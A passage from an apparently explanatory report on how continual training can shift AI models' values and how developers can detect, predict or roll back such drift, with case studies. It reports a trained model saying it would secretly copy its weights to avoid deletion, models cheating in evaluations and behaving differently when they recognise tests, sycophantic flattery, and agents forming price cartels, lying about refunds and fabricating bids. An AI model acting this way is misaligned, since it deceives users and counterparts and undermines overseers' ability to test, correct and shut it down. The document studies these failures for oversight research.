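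The 500 missed items are only 0.05% of what the model trains on. That share may be harmless, but the absolute number can matter too. In one Llama model, 25 harmful examples were enough to defeat layer freezing. Even a perfect filter would leave some risk, because training on random subsets of harmless data can also break a model's safety. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how each item would change the model, instead of judging it by its meaning.

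### Scoring items by their likely effect

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, score each example z by the length of its gradient:

G(z) = ‖∇L(z)‖

A large G means that training on the example changes the weights a lot. For each batch, their program sets aside examples with unusually high or low loss, calculates G for the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose G is closest to the median. They trained three chat models with LoRA in four stages, first on general instructions, then school maths, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

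| Model | Ordinary training | Random selection | Middle gradients | Lowest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The models trained on middle gradients did about as well on their tasks as the ordinarily trained ones, or better. Choosing the lowest gradients reduced their scores by another 0.8 to 1.9 points. The middle-gradient method needed 51% more computation than ordinary training.

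Part of the benefit could come from changing the model less. Bach and colleagues argue against this because clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, barely helped Qwen2.5-7B. But the optimiser they used already rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so clipping may have changed the steps very little. Stopping ordinary training once the weights had moved equally far would be a better comparison.

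The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, where a chat model would normally write at length. So the method picks out mismatches of format, much as He and colleagues found that lists were unusually damaging, and has no particular tendency to remove value-laden text. If a model is supposed to learn news, the method might discard some of the facts it needs, because a fact that contradicts what the model learned earlier should produce a high loss and a large gradient.

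Persona vectors allow a more targeted score. Given a vector v for a trait such as sycophancy, projection difference compares the training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have written itself:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) stands for the model's activations on prompt x and answer y. Suppose two training answers both score 3 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answer to the first prompt scores 2.8, the difference is only 0.2, and training on that example adds little sycophancy. If its own answer to the second scores 0.5, the difference is 2.5, and the example deserves attention. The vector filter, a version that needs less compute, skips the model's own answers and so treats the two examples alike.

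Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, go further and estimate how training on an example z would change the trait:

score = ∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here, f_v(x_test) measures how strongly the model's activations point along v on a test prompt, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula resembles the gradient product that He and colleagues used, except that it compares each example with a trait rather than with a particular harmful answer.

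Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice or mistaken maths. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" or sycophantic it became. Concept Influence did best throughout. The two faster methods, the vector filter and projection difference, were competitive when the bad examples resembled the trait, as with malicious opinions. They were unreliable on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter, 39 hours with projection difference and two weeks with Concept Influence, plus the time to calculate H⁻¹.

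They also tried real data, a collection of conversations that volunteers had written to train assistants. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Filtering this heavily works well for teaching a model to follow instructions, which may not take many examples, but it would work very badly for teaching facts, because the model couldn't learn most of the facts in the discarded 95%.

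### Predicting which values will move

The trait scores require a developer to decide in advance which trait to look for. This would be less of a problem if training on one value affected only values that sound similar, but *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found almost no sign of that.

They drew up 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralising. They trained separate copies of four models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and tested each copy on all 66 using scenarios in which two values conflict. If a is how often the original model acted on a value and a′ is how often the trained copy did, the effect is

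- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the model acted on the value more often, and
- (a′ − a) / a if it did so less often.

A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects without using the training results. The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at just 0.05 with how training on one affected the other. The similarity between their persona vectors, taken from the model's activations as it applied each value, correlated at 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on value A can affect value B more than training on B affects A.

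The 0.05 is discouraging for a developer who sorts data by meaning, because a label such as "empathy" may be accurate and still be almost no help in predicting what else will change. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The 0.45 is an improvement, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank. The models in the study were also deliberately trained on values, so the results may not apply to the fainter values in a software manual.

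Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, asked people to predict how training data would change a model's behaviour. They assembled 6,575 datasets that looked like ordinary training data but made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. The examples in one dataset were everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. About 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. The problem has also occurred outside experiments, when a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

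Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read a selection of these datasets and, for each, picked one of the eight behaviours that they thought it would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and a frontier language model was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, while random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

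The 57% is better evidence than the 86% that the model could tell the datasets apart. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study happened to cause. Someone who gave that answer for every dataset, without reading any of them, would have scored higher than the researchers.

Ye and colleagues chose these datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict, so the results don't show how common such side effects are in ordinary data. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. The effects of the most surprising datasets also carried over to other models less often. Still, an expert's opinion that a dataset looks harmless is evidently not a reliable sign that it is.

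### Traits that leave no trace in the meaning

A cleverer reader might have understood the text in those datasets, but no reader could detect subliminal learning by reading the training data. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) reproduce the standard demonstration in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They give a "teacher" model a fondness for dogs, for example, and have it write lists of numbers. They discard any output in the wrong format, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names dogs more often than it did before training.

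The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. A classifier that judges text by its meaning would pass the first kind and might even favor the second.

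Researchers can partly locate the signal. If several teachers with different favourite animals write the same list, their outputs are almost identical, differing at scattered "divergence tokens" that make up about a tenth of the data. Ignoring those tokens during training removes most of the effect. But finding them requires versions of the teacher with other preferences, which a developer can't easily make without knowing what trait to look for.

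Weckbecker and colleagues therefore tested scores based on gradients, including an influence function like the one in Concept Influence. In a Qwen model that learned to like dogs, the top-scoring tenth of the tokens produced as much of the preference as the whole dataset. Scoring whole examples worked much less well, probably because the few important tokens were spread over many examples. This method recovered a good part of the effect in Qwen, little in Llama, and almost nothing in OLMo except when the preference was for dogs. They found no consistent reason for the differences.

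The evidence for subliminal learning comes mostly from teachers and students that began as the same model, and results across different models are mixed. These experiments don't cover human-written pages, but they closely resemble a deployed model learning from its own past answers or those of a sibling model. The paraphrase study suggests that recording where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may work when reading the data fails.

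### Judging a dataset as a whole

A slant that nobody could find in one item may be obvious in ten thousand. Suppose a slanted source shifts the average score on some trait by a tenth of the standard deviation between items. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it is as large as the shift with 100 items and a tenth as large with 10,000. Developers can also detect selective use of facts this way, for example by noticing that a thousand leaflets never mention side effects.

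Preference data, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, suits this approach well. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active in each answer, grouped related concepts, and predicted how training would change each group from how much more common it was in the chosen answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data, a public collection called Dolci. Across the dataset, their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed (R² = 0.9). For particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only 0.1% of the data, they explained 58%.

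Inspecting the data also showed that the chosen answers in some parts of it complied with unsafe requests, which the makers of Dolci presumably didn't intend. The trained model did become less safe. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a similar result for Olmo-3-7B. Its safety-related values grew stronger in one stage of training and weaker in the preference stage that followed. The researchers predicted the changes in its values with a correlation of 0.74, using only the preference data and the model's activations.

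These results are much better than anyone has obtained by reading single items, but they come from an easier problem. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, whereas surprising side effects tend to appear on other subjects. Preference data also pairs each preferred response with a rejected one. A software manual has no rejected version, so a developer would have to compare it with what the model would have written, as projection difference does. Showing someone the whole dataset isn't enough either, since the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study could open all 150 or so examples in each one. Running activation-based methods on the Transluce datasets would be a harder test of whether they can find what readers miss.

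A developer who finds a slant doesn't have to throw the dataset away. Bhalla and colleagues suggest correcting the reward r that training maximises:

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in training data to compare remedies. Correcting the reward suppressed these traits more reliably than ignoring the individual words that carried them, which makes sense if overconfidence lies in the whole manner of an answer.

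Someone still has to decide what an unslanted dataset looks like. Training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so a developer would sometimes have to choose between balanced data and an unchanged model. If a model learns from each conversation as it happens, there is also no complete dataset to inspect, and the developer would have to hold the material back, perhaps for a day, until there was enough to judge. The developer could then train a copy of the model on that batch and test it before updating the real one. This avoids having to predict the effect from the data, but it works only for changes that the tests can detect.

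## Detecting whether values moved after an update

After training a copy of a model on new material, a developer can give the original and the copy the same prompts and compare their answers. The comparison needs a control, a second copy trained on neutral data for the same length of time and with the same settings. Without it, the developer can't separate the effect of the new material from the effect of further training in general.

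*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* shows how much a control can matter. In new situations, the trained models chose among six replies, each expressing a different belief about themselves. Training on emotionally neutral reactions raised the share of choices expressing the belief "I am worthy" by 14 to 24 percentage points in three models. Training on reactions that expressed that belief raised it by only 5 to 17 points more than the neutral data did. Someone who only compared the models before and after training would have attributed the whole shift to the belief, even though neutral data largely reproduced it. The "neutral" data was evidently slanted too, so one control may not be enough.

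### What each kind of test can miss

Refusal tests are easy to run and score, but they cover only refusals and can miss changes relevant to honesty. The models in the first-person study kept refusing harmful requests. But on questions that both versions could answer correctly, the models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to believe they were capable.

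In a value questionnaire, a model states its position or rates how much it agrees with a statement. Its answers may differ from its behavior, so Geng and colleagues measured both. Rating scales can also be too coarse. In the first-person study, standard self-report scales detected whether a model had become more positive or negative about itself, but couldn't distinguish between its beliefs about worth, competence and being loved.

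Forced choices make a model give up one value for another, as in the scenarios that Liu and colleagues used. They can reveal priorities that a questionnaire misses, since a model can rate both honesty and kindness as very important. But many researchers don't have the model write an answer. They calculate the probability it assigns to each available reply and count the most probable as its choice. Using this method, the first-person study measured a shift of about 22 points in one Llama model. After the researchers subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, the shift was 6 points and no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the original shift therefore came from the model assigning higher probability to certain sentences regardless of the situation.

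In an automated audit, one model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores them. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using the open-source tool Petri to compare the original Qwen3-32B with a version trained on 6,903 invented documents. The documents reported that in 2027 a "Machine Cognition Consortium" had found some advanced AI systems to be moral persons. Petri put both models through seven scenarios, usually five times each.

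In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person and, in one run, said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. A fixed list of questions might miss this kind of change. But the judge also marked the model down for inventing the Consortium, which its training had taught it was real. In another scenario, the bad scores came mostly from made-up tool calls and had little to do with values. The two models behaved much alike in the remaining five scenarios, but five conversations are weak evidence, because a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 20 has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of them.

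### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests before an update and 96% after it. It now helps with twice as many, but a test with 100 prompts would probably not reveal this. The developer would expect two failures before and four after, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. For n separate prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is

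SE = √[(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / n]

If an update lowers a model's score on a values test by about 2 percentage points, 100 prompts per model are too few to detect the drop reliably, because the standard error of the difference between the old and new scores is 2.4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the drop must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 1,140 prompts per model.

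Using the same prompts for both models helps, because the developer can ignore every prompt on which they agree. If the update turned refusal into compliance on 3% of prompts and compliance into refusal on 1%, about 780 prompts would be enough to detect the net shift of 2 percentage points. If the same net shift came entirely from refusals becoming compliance, about 390 would be enough. Asking each prompt five times is a poor substitute for using five times as many prompts, since a model tends to treat the same request the same way.

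A test of this kind that is small enough to be practical will probably miss very rare failures. If a model helps with one harmful request in 10,000, a test with 1,140 prompts has an 89% chance of finding no failures. As a rule of thumb, if a model refuses all n harmful requests in a test, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 straight refusals, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that received a million harmful requests a year would help with about 1,000 of them.

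The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that reduces the sampling an evaluation needs by continuing where results are uncertain and stopping where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Following opinions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during training, which shows when the models' opinions moved as well as how far. They collected 550 questions that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

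If v(T)ₛ is the average probability of stance s on topic T, the drift magnitude is

M = v_end(T)ₛ − v_start(T)ₛ

Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before v(T)ₛ comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. If support starts at 0.30, ends at its peak of 0.50, and enters that interval after 90 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is 0.09.

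Bhatia and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models that had only been pre-trained and taught them to follow instructions. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of just 0.09. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability (0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts resembled the stances in the datasets, where 72% of WildChat's immigration examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

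The researchers then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and concluded that this stage rarely changed the models' values. That conclusion seems too strong, because on climate change two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had on immigration. They plausibly attribute the smaller shifts to ordinary preference data, in which the two answers usually differ in style rather than stance. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation, which penalises divergence from the starting model, still left it unchanged.

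Because the drift came early, a developer could check for it cheaply by testing a model a tenth of the way through an update, before paying for the rest. But these models had no alignment training beforehand, so their opinions may have been unusually easy to move. A stance is also an imperfect sign of a value. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and a model that copies this habit may have changed how it talks without changing its values. The averages can also hide changes, because shifts towards support on half the questions and equal shifts away from it on the rest would produce a score of zero.

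### Comparing the models' activations

Behaviour tests cover only the prompts their designers included. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking whether the mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each update. This check could be quick enough to run every time and might reveal damage before the model's answers change. The Initiative adds that methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns are not yet mature.

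The simplest approach is to run the same text through both models and average the difference in their activations:

δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

To measure movement along a persona vector v, the developer calculates v · δ / ‖v‖. Unlike a persona vector, a crosscoder can reveal changes that nobody anticipated. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models, and rebuilds each model's activations from the same feature strengths fᵢ:

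h_old ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,old and h_new ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ,new

If dᵢ,old is almost zero and dᵢ,new is not, feature i seems to exist only in the updated model. Researchers have used crosscoders to study how chat training changes a model, but also found faults in the method that needed correcting.

A change in activations matters more if it affects what the model does. In the first-person study, the researchers used just 12 test items to estimate the direction training had moved the activations, then added that direction to the untrained model. At best, this produced 30% to 60% of the shift in choices that training had caused. Other work looks for changes in what a model represents as true. *Layer of Truth (2025)* continues training a model on falsehoods and probes its middle layers, where a shift might appear before it reaches the output. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares training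 on falsehoods with training on neutral information, and reports that the falsehoods make true and false statements harder to separate inside the model.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models that had each learned something narrow. Twenty had learned invented facts, six gave bad advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had picked up a love of cats from lists of numbers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after this training, averaging the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training. They then translated the differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations to see what it would write. For a model trained on false baking advice, one of the top words was "culinary".

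An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what each model had learned. With five further questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. A second agent, which could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences, did so for 39%. Naming specific details was harder. The first agent did this well for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

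The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could lower its training loss by always favouring that subject, even on unrelated text. The trace faded when Minder and colleagues mixed in ordinary pre-training text. One ordinary document for every ten about the false fact reduced it a lot, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably name even the subject. The mixing also weakened belief in the false facts in a small Llama model, but belief weakened less in the two other models they tried. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

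This is a problem for monitoring deployed models. Their updates would usually cover many subjects, and developers using rehearsal would also mix in old data to help prevent forgetting, both of which may hide the trace. Even a readable trace would mostly show what the training data was about, which the developer already knows. It would not by itself show whether the model had become less honest.

### Separating drift from justified change

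A model that has learned something new should change some of its answers. The developer can estimate how many by giving the old model the new fact in its prompt and comparing its choices with the updated model's.

Suppose the old model recommends early treatment for blood pressure in 30% of test cases, and in 70% when the new guideline is in its prompt. If the updated model does so in 72%, the guideline accounts for nearly all of the change. If the figure is 90%, 20 points remain unexplained. If a control update moves the figure by only a point or two, training in general is unlikely to be responsible. The developer should compare the models case by case, because two models can recommend treatment equally often but for different patients.

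The LessWrong post comes close to a full trial of this method. Its author asked 50 questions about an AI system caught stealing from its user because it thought it deserved pay. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did in 38% of its answers. When the original model had a summary of the Consortium's findings in its prompt, it sided with the AI much more often than the trained model did. So on these questions, the training caused no more sympathy than the information alone. The author ran out of time and money before auditing the prompted model, so it is unknown whether that model would also have endorsed copying its weights.

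The first-person study made a similar comparison for models' beliefs about themselves. Stating the belief in the prompt, sometimes with examples from the training data, reproduced the behavioural effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so the effects seem to come mostly from the belief. These changes in behaviour were hardly justified, though, because nothing had shown that the models were worthless or incapable.

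The method assumes that a model treats a fact in its prompt as it would treat one it had learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* proposes special training to make models do this, and counts an answer as a failure if the model attributes the fact to its instructions. Without such training, a model may not fully accept the fact, and the developer would then mistake a justified change for drift. Geng and colleagues also found that long texts can shift a model's opinions in ways the facts in those texts don't warrant. The prompted model may therefore drift too, which could lead the developer to mistake drift for a justified change.

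The updated model may also fail to recall what it learned. The LessWrong author suspected that the trained model needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to recall the Consortium. Putting the fact in both models' prompts would reduce this problem, so if they still chose differently, a difference in recall would be a less likely explanation. None of this works well for skills, which are hard to state in a prompt, or for an update containing 100,000 facts.

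### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The fictional CodeBot might learn to be more careful with anything that looks like a test, and AISI has found that real agents can learn a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026, it ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and put together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of their hacking abilities.

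To check whether an update changed a model's behaviour in ways that tests miss, a developer could write each request in two versions, one that resembles a test and one modelled on real conversations. Suppose the model refused 98% of both versions before an update, and afterwards refused 98% of the test-like requests but only 90% of the realistic ones. The test-like version alone would have missed the change. The realistic version might still contain clues that it is a test, so developers also need to monitor the model in use. AISI's May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as separate parts of oversight.

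### Many small updates

Slow drift can also go unnoticed. If each daily update lowers the refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point, a test with 1,140 prompts, whose standard error is about 0.7 points, will almost never distinguish today's model from yesterday's. After 20 days, the refusal rate will have fallen from 98% to 96%. The developer therefore has to keep comparing the model with the version that evaluators originally tested. But the model legitimately learns more as time passes, so it becomes less practical to put everything it has learned in the old model's prompt.

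If every user's copy learns separately, evaluators can't test each one after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying trajectories instead, the paths that a system's abilities and tendencies can take as it learns. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long series of sessions in a sandbox. Some copies would follow a script, some would talk to simulated users who react to what the system does, and some would choose their own next task. At intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off and run the usual tests.

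Each run would provide examples of a system's state, what it experienced next and how it then behaved. Evaluators could use these examples to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. A developer could then step in before the change happened.

In their position paper, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two problems that could defeat their proposal. The first is that learning may be chaotic. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubled with each session, a difference of 0.001 would grow to about 1 in ten sessions, and no monitor could measure the starting state precisely enough to forecast much further. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour. Even if a thousand sandbox runs all end well, an unusual sequence of users could still lead the system into a bad pattern.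 No number of runs can prove that either problem is absent, although a single run can be enough to reveal one. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to avoid these problems, for example with update rules that shrink small differences instead of amplifying them.

### When to roll back

Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how a system will change, or when the system is moving towards behaviour nobody has studied. The Oxford Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. Neither specifies how much change should trigger these measures.

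Rolling back a model after every detectable shift would be a bad policy. A developer who checks 100 traits at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms from a model that hasn't changed, and each rollback discards what the model has learned since the last saved copy. Pausing keeps that learning, so it would make sense to pause whenever a shift exceeds what the control updates produce, and then repeat the test on fresh prompts. If the shift is still there, affects safety behaviour and is larger than the new facts explain, the developer should restore the earlier version. For the worst behaviour, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, one confirmed case ought to be enough, since waiting for statistical significance would mean waiting for more cases.

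A change can be unacceptable even if the facts explain it. The model that endorsed secretly copying its weights may have always valued moral persons and just learned that it was one. If the original model would also endorse the copying after reading the Consortium's report, restoring that model would solve the problem only until it read the report.

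## What updates to deployed systems have shown

Cases from real products can show that an update changed a model's behaviour in public even though the developer had tested it, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the updates that went well or went wrong unnoticed. They also rarely isolate a cause, since a commercial update usually changes many things at once. In most cases, the developer trained a new version and released it, rather than the model learning while people were using it.

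### A chatbot that learned from strangers

Tay is the best-known exception. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 with the persona of a good-natured young American. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged posts, and that it then began writing its own. Microsoft took it offline within a day. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

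Parroting is weak evidence of changed values, because a program that repeats whatever people tell it may never have had values to change. The posts Tay composed itself are better evidence, though they could have come from stored phrases rather than altered weights. Tay also predates modern alignment training, so it provides little evidence about whether such training survives later learning. It does show that a developer may have little time to respond when hostile users find a system that learns from them.

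### An update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, caused harmful behaviour without any attack by users. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update reached all users on 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

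The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose training rewards each answer by

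R = (1 − w) r_main + w r_user

where r_main is the main signal's score, r_user reflects what users like, and w is the weight on the latter. An honest answer about a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change sets w at 0.15, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.65. If a second change raises w to 0.30, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. A developer who tested either change separately would see no problem.

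The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

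That trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also just been used as one of the signals to train the model. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the trial. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid closer attention to it. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with deception, personality or other behaviour could now block a release even when the metrics were good.

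The fictional CodeBot would go wrong in much the same way, by learning to satisfy users who push back. But GPT-4o's case doesn't show that learning facts causes sycophancy. The fresher data may or may not have contributed, and OpenAI published no separate tests of the update's components. Restoring the old version didn't isolate the cause either, because it removed the whole update, including the improvements.

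### Business skills and dishonesty

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to the problem of teaching a model a skill without changing its values. Anthropic reports in the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and later found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which it released on 28 May 2026.

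The behaviour had shown up in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, to make money, recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Andon Labs found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it than in the earlier models.

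Opus 4.8 was more honest in other settings too. Anthropic found it about a quarter as likely as Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, and its rate of bad behaviour in a test of overconfidence fell tenfold. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this improvement came from dropping the business training.

The losses were also large. The table compares the two models in the vending simulation and in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The attack rates are per attempt, with reasoning on and Anthropic's additional safeguards off.

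| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful attacks, coding | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful attacks, computer use | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful attacks, web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.8 had poorer business results than Opus 4.7, even though it did better on nearly all of Anthropic's other capability tests. Anthropic attributes the poorer results to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

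Some of the lost profit probably has another cause. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. Opus 4.8's balance was 73% below Opus 4.7's at maximum effort, but 27% below at high effort, where this problem mattered less. Opus 4.8 also made ordinary management mistakes that had nothing to do with resisting crooks, such as leaving its machine mostly empty and keeping its prices high after sales had stopped.

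The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that dropping the training also weakened the model's resistance to prompt injection. This is plausible because a hidden instruction and a fraudulent invoice both exploit an agent's trust in what it reads. The browsing result suggests otherwise, but the attacks in that test had been developed against Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 less often mistook harmless content for an attack, so the model may have become less suspicious in general. Anthropic believes its safeguards close the gap in practice, but in computer use with safeguards on, 5.1% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Opus 4.7, though there were only 14 test cases.

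It isn't clear which part of the training caused the dishonesty. Recognising a scam mostly takes knowledge, while some bargaining tactics, such as inventing a rival offer, are themselves dishonest. If only the bargaining training caused the problem, Anthropic could have kept the rest. But even apparently harmless training could have affected the model's behaviour more broadly, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of models trained on each part separately, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

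It is also unclear how far Opus 4.8's values improved. When it declined to collude, it usually reasoned about the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, so its good behaviour there may have depended on what it thought the simulation would penalise.

Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business ability while keeping the model honest, but its next models did not achieve both in this simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the old tactics in June, such as lying to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in ten. Fable 5 still earned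 less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating suppliers' bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the competitive version of the simulation, and Andon Labs never saw it accept an offer to fix prices. This suggests that a model can, to some extent, succeed in business without being dishonest, even if Anthropic's training had linked the two.

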